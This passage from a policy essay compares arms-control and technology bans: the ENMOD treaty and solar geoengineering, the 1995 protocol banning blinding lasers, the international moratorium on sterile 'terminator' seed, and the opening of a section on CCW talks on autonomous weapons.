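The evidence mostly favours the sceptical reading for the United States in 1974. The sacrifice was small but not zero, because the Joint Chiefs preferred to keep every option and the Pentagon saw possible value in disrupting the ionosphere. The Soviet side is harder to judge. The Pentagon study described a comprehensive Soviet programme of environmental modification, which suggests that Moscow was more interested, but the treaty allowed it to continue its research.

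A better test would involve a party that could break the ban and had a strong military reason to. The nearest case may be the destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in 2023, during a war between two parties to ENMOD. Jarose argues that if Russia destroyed the dam deliberately, it probably violated the treaty, because the flood was widespread and severe. Her argument depends on a broad reading of "manipulation". If that reading is right and Russia did destroy the dam deliberately, the treaty did not restrain a party with a strong motive. Nobody used the treaty's complaint procedure afterwards, and Russia could have vetoed any action by the Security Council.

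### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, consider spraying technically feasible and affordable for many states and even some private actors. They also think existing international law would only weakly constrain a country acting alone.

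SRM360's *Does International Law Prohibit SRM* takes the view that ENMOD applies only to hostile activities, so deliberately changing the climate over an enormous area is not enough to break it. On this reading, a government that cooled the planet to protect its own people from heat would not violate the treaty, even if the rains then failed in a neighbouring country.

Jarose reads the treaty slightly more broadly. She argues that it also covers military use in peacetime, that a state can violate it through work on its own territory, and that the state need not have intended the harm. She applies this to the military bases China has built on coral reefs in the South China Sea. By the same logic, an air force that sprayed particles for a military purpose might break the treaty if the results damaged another party to it. A civilian ministry could use identical aircraft to cool its cities without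 falling under the treaty.

Murphy and Obregón Gieseken are more concerned about openly hostile uses. They argue that science has caught up with techniques that seemed imaginary in 1977, and that climate change may give armed forces more reason to try them. They also cite scholars who see ENMOD as a promising forum for governing solar geoengineering in general. Using it that way would require at least ten parties to want a conference, and fewer than ten did in 2013.

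Governments have made little progress elsewhere. A proposed resolution on geoengineering failed at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019, and the assembly was still divided on the subject in December 2025. In May 2026 a working paper from the UN Environment Programme concluded that solar geoengineering is not "a viable climate response". The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026) welcomed the paper's candour. The initiative campaigns for an agreement not to use the technology at all, so nobody would have to prove a hostile purpose.

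## The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons

ENMOD mostly banned weapons that nobody could build, but blinding lasers were much closer to use. States banned them on 13 October 1995. A Chinese company had been advertising one since that spring, and the US Army had ordered a different one six weeks before the ban. The ban, Protocol IV of the CCW, forbids its parties to use lasers designed to blind people permanently or to transfer them to anyone.

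Lasers blind because the eye focuses the beam onto the retina, its light-sensitive lining. Many of the laser rangefinders that armies have used since the mid-1960s can also damage eyes. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) reports that the retina is most at risk from wavelengths between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres, and the rangefinder on the American M1 tank works at 1,064. Rangefinders and blinding weapons therefore differ mostly in what armies use them for, and negotiators spent much of their time trying to define that difference.

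### Nine years of persuasion

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland brought a draft resolution to the International Conference of the Red Cross. The draft suggested that existing law might already forbid blinding soldiers with lasers, because doing so would cause unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states interested in such weapons opposed the draft, and that most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference settled for a general appeal to take care when developing new weapons.

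The ICRC then held four expert meetings. In June 1989 specialists in lasers, eyes, psychology and law agreed that the problem deserved more study. The second meeting, in mid-1990, examined how the weapons worked and what they did to the eye. In November 1990 doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban were arguing that it was better to be blinded than killed. The last meeting, in April 1991, brought together 37 government officials from 22 countries. They disagreed about whether the law already prohibited blinding soldiers, but most wanted a specific treaty, preferably as a new CCW protocol.

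Most governments still had little interest. Doswald-Beck found that officials readily accepted that the law should protect civilians, but that many struggled with the idea that it limited how badly an army could injure enemy soldiers in battle. In 1993 France asked for a CCW review conference to tighten the rules on landmines, and only persistent pressure from Sweden left room on the agenda for a new protocol.

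### What changed governments' minds

In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The ICRC also sent delegates to several capitals and won support from the World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' groups. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol.

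The United States was the only country to oppose having a protocol at all. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, reports that the US delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties it would create for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. The conference was likely to work by consensus, so one determined objector could have stopped the protocol.

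Two new products then made the threat more credible. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited its tripod-mounted "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines, and its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the main uses. The other product was the American Laser Countermeasure System, a 42-pound device mounted on an M16 rifle. The US Army said the device could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign because officials could no longer tell themselves such weapons were far in the future.

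An earlier Human Rights Watch report, in May 1995, had identified ten American laser weapon programmes, and the Pentagon began a high-level review of its policy. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, urging him to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind. On 31 August the army signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 of the rifle systems and 25 low-power training versions. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations for a ban.

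Campaigners deserve considerable credit for the timing of the ban, but the weapon had few supporters. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. The operator needs a clear line of sight, smoke weakens the beam, and it is hard to tell whether a shot has hit anyone. The army sent prototypes to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them. In Somalia in January 1995 the American commander, Anthony Zinni, refused to let his troops dazzle people with experimental lasers. Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers, and one of his officials, Jan Lodal, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

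American forces also had reason to fear the weapon in other hands, since an army whose advantage depends on good optics has more to lose than most if blinding lasers become common. A Marine Corps document that Peters quotes warned that marines who looked at the enemy through binoculars now risked permanent blindness. The ICRC told the 1995 conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts had estimated that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most.

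The Pentagon gave up a weapon of doubtful value, but this was a bigger sacrifice than ENMOD had required, because the army had a manufacturer, a signed contract and a plan to buy about 2,500 of the rifle systems.

### What "specifically designed" meant

The ICRC had wanted to ban blinding with any weapon, but several governments would accept only a ban limited to lasers. In January 1995 the chairman of the preparatory talks proposed a draft with three short articles. It prohibited using laser beams against people's eyesight as a method of warfare, prohibited using weapons "primarily designed to blind", and exempted incidental blinding by lasers with a legitimate use.

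The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. The German ambassador Wolfgang Hoffmann, who chaired the laser talks, set aside only four half-days for them. The American delegation proposed defining the weapon in the words of Perry's announcement, which used "specifically designed" in place of "primarily designed". France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would make a laser with any other function legal. Britain preferred to keep "primarily". The United States said several times that its wording covered a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions.

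France's reading would have repeated the "sole object" weakness of the 1899 gas declaration. The ICRC's delegate argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word that was also hard to translate, and urged the conference to write the American meaning into the text. The conference agreed, and Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

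The American rifle system shows how much depended on this phrase. The Pentagon described it as a device to find and destroy enemy optical equipment and denied that it was meant to blind anyone permanently. But a 1994 army legal review acknowledged that the weapon had an "ancillary antipersonnel effect" and did not rule out using it to blind people. The three readings would have treated the system as follows.

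| Meaning of "specifically designed" | Favoured by | Would it ban the rifle system? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusively | France | No, because the rifle also disabled electronic sights. |
| Primarily | Britain | Not on the army's description. Perhaps, if its main job in practice was to blind people looking through sights and binoculars. |
| As one function among several | United States, and the final text | Yes, if the designers intended it to blind the naked eye as well. No, if that was only a side effect. |

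Even under the broadest reading, lawyers could dispute whether an "ancillary effect" is a function. The army's lawyers had reviewed and approved using the rifle against people, which makes the blinding look more like a function than an accident. But Article 1 also applies only to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or one with glasses or contact lenses. A lawyer could have argued that the rifle was legal because it was built to attack people looking through magnifying optics. Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had worded its new policy to protect all its existing laser weapons.

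The Pentagon cancelled the rifle system on 5 October, the day the negotiators settled their text, even though the United States might have been able to defend the weapon under the treaty. A spokesman said the programme "did not fit in under the proscription against blinding lasers", which could mean either that the ban covered the weapon or that it didn't.

Article 1 still defines the banned laser by its purpose, and nobody in Vienna proposed defining it by its technical characteristics instead. The ICRC thought such a definition would be extremely difficult to write. Some rangefinders had much the same specifications as the weapons, so a technical definition could easily have covered them too.

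### Blinding someone with an ordinary laser

A soldier can blind someone by pointing a laser rangefinder at their eyes, and a ban on one kind of weapon does not prevent this. The chairman's draft would have done so by prohibiting the use of any laser beam to blind people as a method of warfare. Most delegations would have accepted that, but Britain and the United States would not. Their soldiers used rangefinders and target markers constantly and would sometimes blind people by accident, and the two governments feared that those soldiers would then face war crimes charges. Britain said it would have to restrict its normal use of lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate.

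Germany replied that governments should worry more about soldiers losing their sight than about soldiers facing trial. Supporters of the general rule also pointed out that criminal law often requires proof of intent, so blinding someone by accident would not be a crime. These were good answers, especially since the draft already exempted incidental blinding, but they did not persuade the two governments.

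The delegates tried several compromises. Germany suggested prohibiting orders to cause permanent blindness, but China objected that this would not cover a soldier who acted on his own initiative. On the evening of 3 October, a small working group produced a text about using lasers "in accordance with their normal function". Sweden thought this too vague and gathered a few delegations for one more informal meeting, which produced the final wording.

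Article 2 requires states using any laser system to take "all feasible precautions" against causing permanent blindness, including training their forces. Some delegates mentioned eye-safe rangefinders as another possible precaution. Article 3 exempts from the ban any blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use of lasers.

The articles do not expressly prohibit a soldier from using a rangefinder to blind someone on purpose. Article 1 does not apply, because the rangefinder was not designed to blind people. Article 2 places its duty on the state. But Article 3 does not protect the soldier, because deliberate blinding is not incidental. Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared that the protocol prohibited all deliberate blinding, and the United States objected to such statements.

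In a memorandum of 1 November 1995, an American army lawyer argued that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual soldier and had meant to prevent only mass blinding. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans, who had led the campaign in Congress, complained to Perry that this reading would make the protocol meaningless. In May 1996 Perry rejected the army's reading and wrote that nobody could use a weapon designed to blind against even one enemy soldier. His answer settled the argument over mass blinding, but it covered only weapons designed to blind, not the misuse of ordinary ones.

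### Binoculars

At the same late meeting on 3 October, delegations added a phrase to Article 3 so that the exemption for incidental blinding includes lasers "used against optical equipment". Some delegations had apparently made this a condition of agreeing to Article 2. France, for example, wanted to keep lasers that detect and disable sensors.

The phrase causes little trouble when the target is a camera. The laser burns out the sensor while the operator watches a screen, so his eyes are safe unless he is in the beam. With binoculars, the light passes through the lenses into the user's eyes. The lenses also gather more light than the eye does alone, which makes the beam stronger, so the laser blinds the user and leaves the binoculars intact.

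Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is direct and deliberate, so Article 3 cannot excuse it, and Peters agrees. Their reading is convincing, but it does not fully solve the problem, because Article 1 prohibits only weapons designed to blind unenhanced vision. A weapon designed purely to blind people through binoculars would seem to fall outside the ban however Article 3 is read.

A laser designed to blind people using binoculars is hard to defend in practice, because one that can do so from several kilometres away will also blind the naked eye at several hundred metres or more. A government would have to maintain that its designers knew this but did not intend it. The conference never settled the question, and the European Parliament complained in November 1995 that the protocol had loopholes for lasers that target optics.

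### How blind is blind?

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. Under the article, a disability is serious if the victim's vision is worse than 20/200, which means being unable to see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have required a worse injury.

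Specialists advised against using a number. The ICRC brought John Marshall, an expert on lasers and the eye, to Vienna to explain why. The 20/200 scale measures how blurred a person's sight is, and doctors developed such definitions largely with cataracts in mind. A laser instead destroys patches of the retina. It can wipe out the centre of a person's vision, which people use to read and recognise faces, or leave blind areas elsewhere that a test of sharpness does not measure. Marshall and Sir John Wilson, an expert from the UN Development Programme, both preferred to describe the injury in words.

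Some delegations insisted on a number so that they could tell whether someone had broken the protocol. One added that its weapons designers also needed a number. The conference kept both the description and the number, and noted that it might revisit the definition.

The article also says that doctors should measure vision "using both eyes". Read literally, this means that a soldier who loses one eye but sees well with the other is not permanently blind. That fits poorly with a treaty about people aiming weapons, because many of them look through a telescopic sight with one eye. The problem matters less because Article 1 depends on what the weapon's designers intended, so nobody has to find a victim whose vision is poor enough to meet the definition.

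### Why the ban covers transfer but not production

Ten states wanted to prohibit production as well as use. Four opposed this, arguing that a production ban would need verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. Hoffmann agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. Inspectors would have had to enter laser factories and determine whether a device that looked like a rangefinder was secretly a weapon. Few governments would have wanted foreign officials examining their targeting systems.

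Transfer was easier to prohibit. Austria argued that a party might otherwise supply the weapons to a state outside the treaty, which could then use them. Most delegations supported a ban on transfer, and the doubtful ones asked their capitals for new instructions in time for the last session. Peters notes that no earlier treaty had prohibited both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon. The rule also addressed the fear that cheap lasers would spread, since it applies to sales to armed groups as well as to states.

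The protocol has no inspections or complaints procedure. Austria proposed an article committing the parties to consult one another about problems, and India strongly supported it, but the delegates ran out of time. A party may research, build and store blinding lasers without breaking the protocol. Perry said in 1996 that his department had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using", but his statement doesn't bind other countries' defence ministries.

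### Lasers that burn people are still legal

The protocol does not cover lasers that kill. In late 2014 the US Navy declared a $40 million laser on the USS Ponce ready for combat. It was designed to burn aircraft and small boats. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, argued in Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* (2015) that although a state may not use a laser designed to blind enemy sailors, the law would allow the navy to burn them to death with a weapon like the Ponce's, provided that it did not set out to cause unnecessary suffering.

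American military lawyers had made a similar case before the ban. In a 1988 army opinion, reprinted in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, they reasoned that weapons are not unlawful merely because they kill or disable. The army also called laser injuries "more humane" than those from comparable weapons.

The ICRC replied that blindness is an exceptionally severe injury. Sight supplies 80 to 90 per cent of a person's sensory stimulation, and no artificial eye can replace it. The choice on a battlefield is also rarely between blindness and death. Peters cites estimates that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and that half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. Human Rights Watch added that armies wanted these lasers to make killing easier, because a soldier who cannot see is an easy target for ordinary gunfire.

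Dunlap found the ICRC's description of blind people as "virtually unable to work or to function independently" insulting, with some reason. He also argued that treatments for blindness were improving. His follow-up, *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* (Just Security, 2015), extended this into a general argument that a ban on a technology stays tied to the science of the time it was written, and that the law should instead judge weapons by their effects.

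The protocol is less vulnerable to this objection than it looks, because Article 4 covers only loss of sight that doctors cannot reverse. If surgeons learned to repair a burnt retina, the injury would no longer count as permanent blindness. Dunlap's stronger point is that the law should not push armies towards deadlier weapons, but he did not identify a case in which an army had to kill people because it could not blind them. The protocol also allows armies to use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

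Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls the distinction between burning and blinding "morally bizarre" but thinks it can be explained. States gave up a narrow, well-understood capability for which they had substitutes. That explains why the ban was possible, but it does less to justify prohibiting blinding and not burning. A ban that also covered burning lasers would have been more consistent, but the United States already considered destroying targets a vital use of lasers.

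### The record since 1995

Protocol IV took effect on 30 July 1998, according to *Commentary on Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1998). UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 111 parties to the protocol as of March 2025, compared with 128 for the CCW as a whole. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria were seriously interested in turning commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. Of the five, only Iraq has joined the CCW.

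As far as outsiders could tell, the two products that had alarmed governments in 1995 were abandoned. The Pentagon ended its rifle programme, and Doswald-Beck saw signs in 1996 that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market. Human Rights Watch's 2015 paper *Precedent for Preemption*, which offered the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, stated that nobody had ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. Crootof, who rejected the comparison with autonomous weapons, agreed that no party had broken the ban.

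Claims about secret production are hard to trust without inspections, but claims about use are more reliable because army doctors would notice large numbers of soldiers with burnt retinas. Evidence of eye injuries also raises doubts about whether states banned blinding lasers before anyone used them. According to a 1997 CIA document quoted on the safety website page *Laser blinding weapons*, Iranian soldiers suffered more than 4,000 documented eye injuries from Iraqi lasers in the war of 1980–88. The CIA concluded that Iraq had used some lasers specifically to cause casualties. A 1990 American military intelligence report also called laser eye injuries in that war "highly probable".

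If the CIA was right, China's delegate was wrong to say in 1996 that the world had outlawed an inhumane weapon before its first use. The ban still came before widespread use, so it was preemptive in the looser sense. And Iraq may have used rangefinders rather than purpose-built weapons, in which case Article 1 would not have covered them.

More recent accusations have mostly concerned temporary effects outside war. In 2018 the Pentagon said that Chinese lasers near Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries in two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard said that a laser from a Chinese ship had temporarily blinded some Filipino crew members. Neither accusation shows a breach of Article 1, which covers only laser weapons designed to blind permanently.

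The purpose test also makes new weapons hard to judge from outside. Rahmi, Danial and Susanti ask how far anyone can assess China's LY-1 laser weapon under the protocol from its technical characteristics. Its power and wavelength could show that it can blind people, but the protocol allows such a weapon if its designers built it only to destroy equipment.

Armies have meanwhile adopted dazzlers, lasers that temporarily overwhelm a person's sight. American forces used them in Iraq, and the US Marine Corps decided in 2018 to buy 1,653 of a newer model. Drollette (2014) observed that soldiers were plainly aiming lasers at people's eyes in combat, while their governments said they did not intend to blind anyone.

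In the 1990s many experts doubted that a safe dazzler was possible, because a beam that dazzles at long range can blind at short range. The marines' model measures the distance to anyone near the beam and lowers its power to protect their eyes. This improvement may have removed much of the demand for permanent blinding. But the laser's safety depends on this automatic control, and an inspector who looked only at the outside of the device could not tell whether someone had changed the setting.

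## The moratorium on sterile seeds

On 3 March 1998 the Delta and Pine Land Company, a cotton-seed firm in Mississippi, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) received a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seed. A farmer could harvest and sell the crop as usual, but seed kept for the next year would not grow. Unlike a blinding laser, sterile seed had an ordinary commercial purpose, since farmers who cannot replant have to buy again, but no company has ever sold it.

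The technical name for the sterile-seed technology is genetic use restriction technology. Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), a campaign group that later became the ETC Group, nicknamed it "terminator". RAFI published its first warning, *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998), less than four weeks after the patent. Sterility is clearly a design feature, because the same seed without the added genes would grow the same crop.

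### How the seed becomes sterile

A company has to grow a new variety for several generations before it has enough seed to sell, so the seed must stay fertile until a farmer buys it. The biologist Martha Crouch explains how the patent solves this problem, using cotton as the example (Crouch, 1998, *How the Terminator Terminates*). The plant carries three added genes:

1. A toxin gene from soapwort, whose product stops a cell from making proteins and so kills it. Its promoter, the stretch of DNA that turns it on, works only in seeds that have almost finished developing. Another stretch of DNA sits between the promoter and the gene and blocks it.
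2. A gene for recombinase, an enzyme that cuts out the blocking DNA and joins the loose ends.
3. A gene for a repressor, a protein that keeps the recombinase gene turned off.

While the company multiplies its seed, the repressor stops the seed from making recombinase, so the block stays in place and every generation is fertile. Just before sale, the company treats the seed with a chemical trigger, such as the antibiotic tetracycline. This disables the repressor, so the seed makes recombinase, which removes the block. The toxin gene's promoter is still inactive, so the farmer's plants grow, flower and form seed normally. When the new seed is full-sized and drying out, the promoter turns on, the toxin builds up and the embryo dies. Because this happens so late, the farmer can still harvest the cotton fibres, which grow from the seed coat, and the seed can still be used for oil and protein.

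In 1998 most of this was still a plan. Government scientists had put the genes into cotton cells and grown normal plants from those cells in a greenhouse, but USDA thought commercial cotton might not be ready until 2004 even at best.

The patent covers more than sterility. In Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues' *Control of plant gene expression* (1998), the first gene can be any that produces "an altered plant phenotype", meaning a changed trait. A company could use the same machinery to control insect resistance, for example. Harry Collins, a vice president of Delta and Pine Land, described such trait switches in SeedQuest's interview *On Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*. Farmers would pay to turn on a trait only in the seasons when they needed it. Their saved seed could still grow, but they might have to pay again for the trait.

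### The case for sterile seed

Collins and USDA argued that sterility would help pay for plant breeding. Most commercial maize farmers already buy new seed every year, because seed saved from hybrids grows into uneven plants. Farmers can replant saved seed of wheat, rice, soybeans and cotton for several years, so companies have less reason to improve those crops. USDA expected sterile seed to attract investment to them and to neglected crops.

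Opponents replied that poor farmers would lose access to new varieties, could not cross them with local plants, and might run short of seed after a bad year. Collins answered that farmers would buy sterile seed only if the better crop was worth more to them than saving seed. USDA added that traditional and public varieties would remain available. That is a reasonable answer for farmers who can plant a good public variety instead, but it does little for other plant breeders. Crouch pointed out that rivals can breed from a hybrid's seed because it is alive, while sterility would make a variety's special genes much harder to use.

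The other argument was containment, since an engineered crop whose seed cannot grow should not spread its added genes to wild plants or other fields. But the pollen of a treated plant carries the toxin gene, ready to act. Crouch warned that if wind or insects carried this pollen to a neighbour's field, some of the neighbour's seed would die too. The dead seed would probably look normal until it failed to come up the following year.

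USDA accepted that the system was unsuitable for crops that spread pollen widely. It planned to start with cotton, soybeans and wheat, which mostly pollinate themselves, while researchers worked on a version with no added genes in the pollen. The first version therefore offered containment mainly in crops whose genes were less likely to spread anyway.

### Monsanto's pledge

Monsanto, the best-known company in crop biotechnology, announced in May 1998 that it would buy Delta and Pine Land, which made it the campaign's main target. India's government banned the technology that year, according to *Farmer-suicide in India*. The international research centres that breed crops for poor countries also barred it from their programmes, as Purdue News later reported. In June 1999 the British company AstraZeneca promised not to sell sterile seed.

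The same month, Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, raised his concerns with Monsanto's board. His foundation was funding research on genetically engineered rice, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of biotechnology. On 4 October Monsanto's chief executive replied with "a public commitment not to commercialize sterile seed technologies" (Shapiro, 1999, *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President*).

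Monsanto gave up little by making the pledge. Shapiro wrote that the company did not yet own any sterile-seed technology, that Delta and Pine Land's version was at least five years from sale, and that it might never work commercially. Graham adds in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle* that the controversy was hurting Monsanto's image and share price and could have scared off potential buyers of the company.

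Shapiro also kept the option of trait switches that leave seed fertile. RAFI's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) called these "Traitor" technology and objected that Monsanto could still control traits vital to a crop's productivity. The objection has some merit, because a farmer whose saved seed has lost its insect resistance may still have to go back to the company, although that seed, unlike sterile seed, would at least produce a crop.

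A voluntary pledge also does not stop a competitor. Delta and Pine Land made no such promise, and USDA agreed to license the technology to it in 2001. RAFI (2001) described it as the only company that had publicly said it would sell sterile seed. Monsanto had tried and failed to buy the company, and did not succeed until 2007. In the meantime, GMWatch's *Monsanto promotes terminator seed technology* complained that a Monsanto employee had helped write a seed-industry paper supporting the technology. The pledge did not forbid this because it covered only sales.

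The pledge probably mattered more for its timing, because when governments took up the issue seven months later, the company with the most to lose politically had already said it could do without sterile seeds.

### The UN decision

In May 2000, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting and using living things, met in Nairobi and adopted *Decision COP V/5*. The decision recommended that products with genetic use restriction technologies "should not be approved by Parties for field testing" until scientific data could justify the tests. It also recommended that commercial use wait for strictly controlled assessments of the effects on nature, food security, health and society.

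The decision is a recommendation, so a government can ignore it without breaking the treaty. The United States, where the patent originated, has never joined the convention. RAFI (2000) thought the text far too weak and accused a minority of delegates from rich countries of failing the rest. But the decision put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to sell the seed, and made that burden hard to meet, because a company may need field tests to collect the data that would justify them.

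Some governments tried to loosen the decision at the next major debate, in Curitiba, Brazil, in 2006. New Zealand, Australia and Switzerland supported assessing the risks case by case, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 March 2006* (2006). Malaysia, speaking for a large group of developing countries, wanted to delete the case-by-case wording, and Argentina and Norway agreed. Case-by-case assessment could have turned a general moratorium into an ordinary application process.

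Third World Network's *CBD's Terminator Technology moratorium reaffirmed, but weakened* reports that Australia also proposed that the parties merely "note" or "recall" their earlier decision. The majority insisted on "reaffirms", the word used in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP 8 Decision VIII/23*. They also dropped the reference to case-by-case assessment.

### The laws of India and Brazil

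India's ban works through plant breeders' rights. Under *The Protection of Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Act, 2001*, a breeder who registers a variety gains the exclusive right to produce and sell it. Most applicants must swear that their variety contains no gene "involving terminator technology" and hand over seed for testing. Anyone can oppose the application within three months of its publication.

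Refusing registration is an odd penalty for seed sterility. Breeders want exclusive rights because other people can grow copies of their seed, which is impossible if the seed is sterile. A company selling sterile seed could therefore manage without registration more easily than most. The Act does not forbid the sale of unregistered varieties, so India would have to stop the sale under other rules.

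The Act's wording is also loose. Its list of definitions omits "terminator technology". Union of India's *Section 29(3) in The Protection Of Plant Varieties And Farmers' Rights Act* (2001) bars varieties involving any technology "injurious to the life or health" of people, animals or plants, and adds that "any technology" includes genetic use restriction. Parliament presumably meant to treat all genetic use restriction technology as injurious, but a lawyer could argue that someone still has to prove the injury.

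Brazil went further in its biosafety law of March 2005, *Lei nº 11.105*, which bans the use, sale, registration, patenting and licensing of the technology. *Direito Penal e Direitos da Personalidade*, by Carvalho and Henriques, discusses these acts as criminal offences. The ban on patents removes much of the reward for inventing or selling a new version.

| Measure | What it covers | Legally binding? | Does it cover trait switches that leave seed fertile? |
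|---|---|---|---|
| Monsanto's pledge, 1999 | "Gene protection systems that render seed sterile" | No | No |
| UN decision, 2000 | Products incorporating "genetic use restriction technologies" | No | Yes |
| India's Act, 2001 | Varieties involving "genetic use restriction technology and terminator technology" | Yes, for registration | Probably, although the Act does not define the terms |
| Brazil's law, 2005 | Engineered plants with sterile reproductive structures, and the use of external chemicals to switch fertility genes | Yes, for use and sale | No, unless the switch affects fertility |

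Monsanto's pledge and the first part of Brazil's definition come close to an effect test. Anyone can check for sterility within about a season by sowing the harvested seed and seeing whether it grows. Trait switches are harder to define. A ban on every gene that responds to a chemical could cover useful crops that have nothing to do with seed saving.

### Why no company sold it

In 1999, more than a dozen companies and public institutes held at least 31 patents with claims on seed sterility, by RAFI's count. But few of these organizations were close to having a product, so campaigners could concentrate on a handful of large companies that cared about their reputations.

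Farmers also had no reason to want sterility itself. They might accept it to get a better variety, but would prefer the same variety with fertile seed. Sterility made the seed more expensive to produce, too. *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming*, a 2020 review, lists the cost of the chemical treatment and the difficulty of propagating the crop among the method's disadvantages.

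Seed companies had substitutes for sterile seed too. They could sell hybrids where the crop allowed it, and Monsanto used patents and contracts to stop farmers replanting its engineered soybeans. Crouch recounts that in 1997 the company ran a full-page advertisement telling farmers that saving patented seed was "not fair to anyone". Contracts are less reliable than sterile seed because a company has to catch the farmers who break them, but they worked well enough for Monsanto to build a large business.

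Governments could also block sterile seeds through their existing approval processes. Engineered crops generally need official approval before field trials and sale, so a government that wanted to follow the UN decision only had to withhold it. It did not need to search farms or seed warehouses, whereas a ban on blinding lasers would have needed inspectors inside weapons factories. China's 2026 rules on AI companions also rely on assessments before launch. But an approval process blocks a product only if officials are willing to refuse it, and the USDA, which co-owned the patent, expected American regulators to approve sterile seed.

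It is hard to say how much the UN decision contributed. Delta and Pine Land could have sought approval in the United States, where the decision did not apply, but it still never sold the seed. This suggests that technical problems, cost and bad publicity were much of the reason. But USDA said that few American farmers saved seed, so the feature was worth most in the countries where the decision did apply. *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* (George, Danciu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the moratorium ended companies' short-term commercial plans but left them free to continue research.

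According to the same article, companies had promoted sterile seed mainly to protect their intellectual property, and the resulting outcry may have had the drawback of making the industry wary of building any kind of genetic containment into its products. Very few engineered organisms released so far have such containment. *Transgene Bioconfinement*, a 2023 review, still describes sterility as promising for switchgrass, poplar and some hemp, which growers can propagate without seed. Those growers would lose little from sterility, so an exemption for such crops would be easier to defend than one for wheat.

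### Attempts to reopen the ban

Brazilian politicians have tried to create a different exemption. Branco (2014) reported that a 2007 bill would have allowed sterile seed for plants engineered to make medical or industrial substances. Sterility would help keep drug-producing plants from spreading into food crops.

Congressman Alceu Moreira introduced a similar bill in April 2015. According to *Nota nº 0285/2015* (2015), a document from Brazil's patent office, the bill would keep products of these plants out of human food and animal feed. ETC Group (2015) warned that Brazil was close to showing "a clear intent to violate the international moratorium". The moratorium is a recommendation, so "violate" overstates its force, but campaigners had reason to worry about what a first exemption might lead to. IHU (2015) called the bill the third attempt to weaken the ban and the most likely to pass.

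The bill had not passed four years later. FPA's *CD PL 1117/2015* (2019), a briefing from the farm lobby's caucus in Congress, supported the bill but noted that the special committee meant to examine it did not yet exist. The UN decision has no expiry date, and the recommendation against approving these seeds is still listed as active on the convention's website.

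## Autonomous weapons: years of talks on a ban

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years. In 1995, governments in the same forum agreed on the text of a ban on blinding lasers at a single conference in less than two weeks. Armies want autonomy far more than they wanted blinding lasers, and autonomy is also much harder to define.

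### A feature that arrives as software

Software updates can let a small attack drone choose its own targets without any change to its frame, camera or explosive charge. At first, a pilot watches the video and steers the drone into a tank by radio. Then an update lets the pilot mark the tank on a screen, and the drone follows and attacks it alone, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A later update lets the drone patrol a stretch of road and attack anything its software classifies as a tank. The drone chooses its own target only after this last update, but it already had much of the code it needed, because following a tank also requires recognising one.

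Autonomy is a design feature in the strict sense, because a drone that lacks it still works with a pilot. But an army that gives up autonomy loses a lot, because an enemy can stop a radio-controlled drone by jamming its signal, and each such drone needs a pilot's full attention.

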